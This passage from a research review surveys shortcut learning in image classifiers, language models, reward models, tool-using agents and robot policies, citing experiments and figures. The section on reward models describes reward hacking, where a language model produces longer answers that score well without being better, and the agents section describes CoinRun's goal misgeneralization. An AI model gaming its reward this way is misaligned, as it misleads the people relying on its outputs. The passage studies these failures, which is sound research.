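Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and cleaner data make CLIP more robust, while more data of the same kind does little. The drops in the table support this, but the error rates suggest that larger networks' mistakes remained about as concentrated on unusual backgrounds, even though they made fewer mistakes on both easy and hard photographs. Among the networks trained on 2 billion LAION images, the smallest misclassified 27% of the easy photographs and 51% of the hard ones, while the largest misclassified 12% and 23%. The unusual background nearly doubled the error rate in both cases, and it raised the rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1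 in all 21 versions that the researchers tested.

Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP did, but this doesn't show that they are more robust in general. Wang and colleagues chose the photographs based on CLIP's failures, and say they did so deliberately. Earlier test sets reflected the failures of ImageNet networks, and each kind of model does relatively well on a test designed around the other.

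The groups may also differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture usually spreads its wings in the sky and folds them in a tree. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that background cues alone don't explain the gap on CounterAnimal. They use a segmentation model to cut each object out of its image and then classify the pieces separately. On the background images of the ImageNet-D set, an image model using this method reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model from 2023. Accuracy on some other tests came close to 100%. However, the method has to pick the right piece, and one of its two ways of picking uses the correct label, which isn't available in practice.

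Pasted backgrounds avoid the problem of pose. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, without any training on Waterbirds, correctly classified 88.3% of that dataset's waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of its landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water. Averaged over the two kinds of bird, accuracy was about 13 points lower when the background conflicted with the bird. By the earlier calculation, this corresponds to about 13% reliance on the background, although nobody had deliberately paired birds with backgrounds in CLIP's training data.

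*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested whether CLIP could tell crabs from spiders. CLIP recognised only about 42% of spiders pictured on a beach, below the 50% expected from guessing. This figure alone is weak evidence that the beach misled CLIP, since a model that answers "crab" too often will misclassify spiders on any background. The paper also reports that CLIP had learned features of the animals as well as misleading ones, which resembles the findings on last-layer retraining.

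*From What to How* (2025) compared several sizes of CLIP with linear classifiers and found CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues. But CLIP did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained written words. Ordinary classifiers are much less prone to these errors because their classes are numbers, not text. Larger CLIP models again did better.

### Adapting a pretrained model

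Engineers often train a pretrained model further on their own data, which can bring the shortcut back. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that training a linear classifier on ImageNet, using features from CLIP's frozen image network, significantly lowered the model's effective robustness. Those features did not change, so the new last layer must have caused the drop. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

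Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on data with artificial spurious features and found that CLIP's training objective gave no more protection against them than ordinary supervised training. This agrees with the experiment on captions. If CLIP's robustness comes from the variety of its training images, further training on images without that variety can undo it.

A test in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applies this to CounterAnimal. It pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and shows each animal against only one background during training, for example, ptarmigans on snow and prairie chickens on grass. Most test photographs swap the backgrounds. The test set also includes held-out photographs that follow the training pattern, so an average over the whole set would partly hide reliance on the background.

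### Prompts and templates

Language models can pick up a shortcut from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In this setting, called in-context learning, the user provides a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern. Tang, Kong and colleagues added irrelevant words or styles to the examples and paired them with one of the labels (*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, 2023). GPT-2 and OPT models tended to follow the added cue, and larger models did so more. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the trend with size may not have continued.

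Evidence on newer models comes from CLADDER, a causal reasoning benchmark released in 2023. It uses templates to generate yes-or-no questions. Each question describes which variables affect which others, gives some probabilities, and asks, for instance, whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome. Researchers can generate new questions, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But a model could still have learned patterns in the templates, because many copies of CLADDER data have been online since 2023.

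Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for such shortcuts. For many questions about treatments, a rule that compares the first two probabilities and checks whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is almost always right. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the text. It averaged 87%, about the same as current language models. The comparison included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026).

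The researchers then removed parts of the questions. Deleting the background conditions, the description of the causal structure, or both lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting probabilities made the questions unanswerable, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, was sensitive to words that should not matter. It answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never did so after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working".

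High scores on CLADDER also didn't carry over to CounterBench, a separate benchmark with similar questions and abstract variable names. Several frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, about chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models had most likely seen CLADDER data in training and learned its patterns.

This explanation is plausible but has two weak points. The random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so some surface cues carry over, and the language models evidently weren't using them. OLMo-3.1-32B, which had probably seen little or no CLADDER data, scored 63.9% before any training on it. The paper calls this close to chance, but it is 14 points above guessing, so some of the frontier models' success with incomplete questions may not require exposure either. Outside researchers can't settle whether the explanation is right without access to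 the companies' training text. The results still show that a model can score well on CLADDER without using the information that formal causal reasoning requires.

### Fine-tuning on biased answers

After pretraining, companies train a language model further to follow instructions and give answers that people want. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested how well three methods for this work with biased data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked as good or bad.

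They used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. In nine training sets, they introduced a bias into either 10% or 90% of the examples. In some sets, every good answer contained a word or date unrelated to its correctness. In others, the good answers came from an unusually narrow range. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three model sizes.

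| Task and bias in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a text, contain certain common words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a text, contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
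| Questions about a text, never found near its start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a text, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Writing with a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

In the remaining two tasks, models had to follow awkward constraints on their sentences, and most scored near zero at both levels.

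Shuieh and colleagues write that models often, but not always, degrade when the bias is stronger. Across nine tasks and three methods, average accuracy fell in 12 of 27 comparisons, and by more than three points in only five. The largest fall, from 46.5% to 10.8%, involved an obvious shortcut. Nearly all the good answers in training were "no answer", so a model that learns to imitate them will say "no answer" even to questions that have an answer.

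The stable scores are harder to interpret because a model that has learned to put "the" or "number" into every solution can still get the sum right, so an accuracy test barely penalises it. To check whether the model had learned the cue, the researchers would have to count how often it used those words, or test whether it preferred a wrong answer with the cue to a right one without it. They also report no results for a model trained on unbiased data, so the figures show only the effect of increasing the bias.

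The differences between methods reflect the tasks more than shortcuts. DPO and KTO did much better than SFT on maths, and SFT did better on questions about texts, but both gaps were already there at 10%. On questions about texts, SFT also had the two largest falls.

### Reward models that score the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its training assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

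1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If people usually choose the longer answer in the training pairs, the reward model can use length as a shortcut. The engineers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which makes the shortcut more harmful than it would be in an ordinary classifier. In what researchers call reward hacking, the language model produces more and more answers that are long without being better, so length becomes a poorer guide to quality than it was in the training pairs.

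Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to prevent shortcut learning in reward models without naming the spurious feature in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's internal description of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the part they call causal. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes that part until the network fails. A further penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. The researchers report that, in tests with Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion weights, the method made reward models more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery.

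It isn't obvious why this should work. If length predicts people's choices in the training pairs, the additional network pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the objective favors keeping it in the causal part. The objective can separate features that predict the preference from those that don't, but spurious features can predict it too. The limit on information may explain the improvement, since it could force the model to drop weaker cues, but a strong length cue should remain.

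### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning can also produce shortcuts without a learned reward model. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so its skills had carried over to the new levels. "Reach the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as shape and location gave the same labels for the stars and moons. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

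CoinRun agents are small networks that start from random weights. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar failure in a pretrained language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (released in 2024), which could call a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which a search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it used.

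The researchers trained three agents on factual questions and maths problems. For each agent, they added a different irrelevant tag to every factual question and left the maths problems unchanged. One tag looked like the number of an entry in a web index, another was the word "reference" in square brackets, and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between markers. They then tested each agent on maths problems with and without its tag. Some of the test problems came from DeepMath, the source of the maths problems used in training, and others came from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems that the agents hadn't trained on.

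| Tag | Test problems | Searches, without tag → with tag | Correct answers, without tag → with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
| "Reference" | DeepMath | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| "Reference" | GSM8K | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |
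| Answer markers | GSM8K | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |

The web index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points. Adding a tag at test time to agents trained without tags raised it by less than two points, so the effect came from training, not just from the tag's meaning.

Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the web index shortcut. The agent searched on 40% of the school problems, apparently ignored what it found, and lost only 1.4 points. The answer markers, by contrast, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points, more than the 9.5-point rise in searches. Needless searches therefore can't explain the whole drop, and training with that instruction must have harmed the agent's answers in some other way too.

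The shortcut appeared only for the search tool. When Yang and colleagues added code-like tags, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems in training, the tags had no clear effect on how often the agent used Python for factual questions. The researchers connect this with what the agent learned. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that precede a reward. Searching made correct answers more likely, so training strengthened both searching and its association with any cue that was present. Using Python brought no visible gain, so training did little to associate it with the tags.

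Tags also had little effect on the use of a tool unless they suggested that tool. Code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. Search-like tags on the maths problems produced no clear increase in Python use.

Yang and colleagues infer from this that agents may become more prone to shortcuts as they become more capable, but the evidence is thin. They compared search, which the agent learned to use, with Python, which it didn't, so any other difference between the two tools could explain the result. A better test would be to train the agent until its maths also improved, then check whether the code-like tags had begun to trigger Python. They also ran only one training run per condition, on a fairly small model, and stronger agents may behave differently.

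The strength of the bias also mattered. Using the answer markers, the researchers varied the share of tagged examples that were factual questions. At 80% or more, the tag raised searches on DeepMath by 12 to 22 points. At 70% or less, it raised them by about two points at most. The change was sharper than in most of the experiments with image classifiers, where reliance grew gradually with the bias. However, the position of the threshold is uncertain because there was only one run at each level.

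To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less for all three tags, and accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems rose to about 92%. The judge adds information about which calls were unnecessary, which the reward for correct answers lacked, much as group labels add information when training a classifier. The reported scores cover only maths problems, so they don't show whether the penalised agent still searched when a factual question required it.

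### Memory and robots

Some agents store notes on past tasks and retrieve them later, so misleading associations can persist. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested four memory systems with three language models. A system called A-Mem raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on simulated household tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. It also raised the share of answers that followed misleading associations in questions built to contain them. For one type, that share rose from 7.3% to 61.8%.

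Part of this increase is unavoidable, because an agent without a memory can't retrieve a misleading note. The paper also defines "spurious" broadly. In one of its examples, tasks that involve heating food both lead the agent to retrieve notes that mention a microwave and make going to the microwave the right action. The note doesn't make the action right, but following it works as long as heating tasks need a microwave.

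Robots that learn from recorded demonstrations show some of the most complete failures. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, positions and instructions in a standard set of simulated tasks. Policies such as OpenVLA and π0 succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks, but their success rates fell to zero in some of the changed versions. Some made the same grasping motion even after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. Random movements almost never complete these tasks, so chance level is also close to zero.

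The same year, Xing, Luo and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, traced part of the problem to how researchers assemble robot data. The Open X-Embodiment collection pools recordings from many laboratories. Recordings from the same laboratory are similar to each other but very different from those made elsewhere, so the camera angle or the table can reveal the task, and a policy can learn to ignore the instruction. Pooled X-rays similarly revealed which hospital they came from. Carefully chosen changes to the recorded images broke the link between scene and task and made policies rely less on such cues, both in simulation and on real robots.
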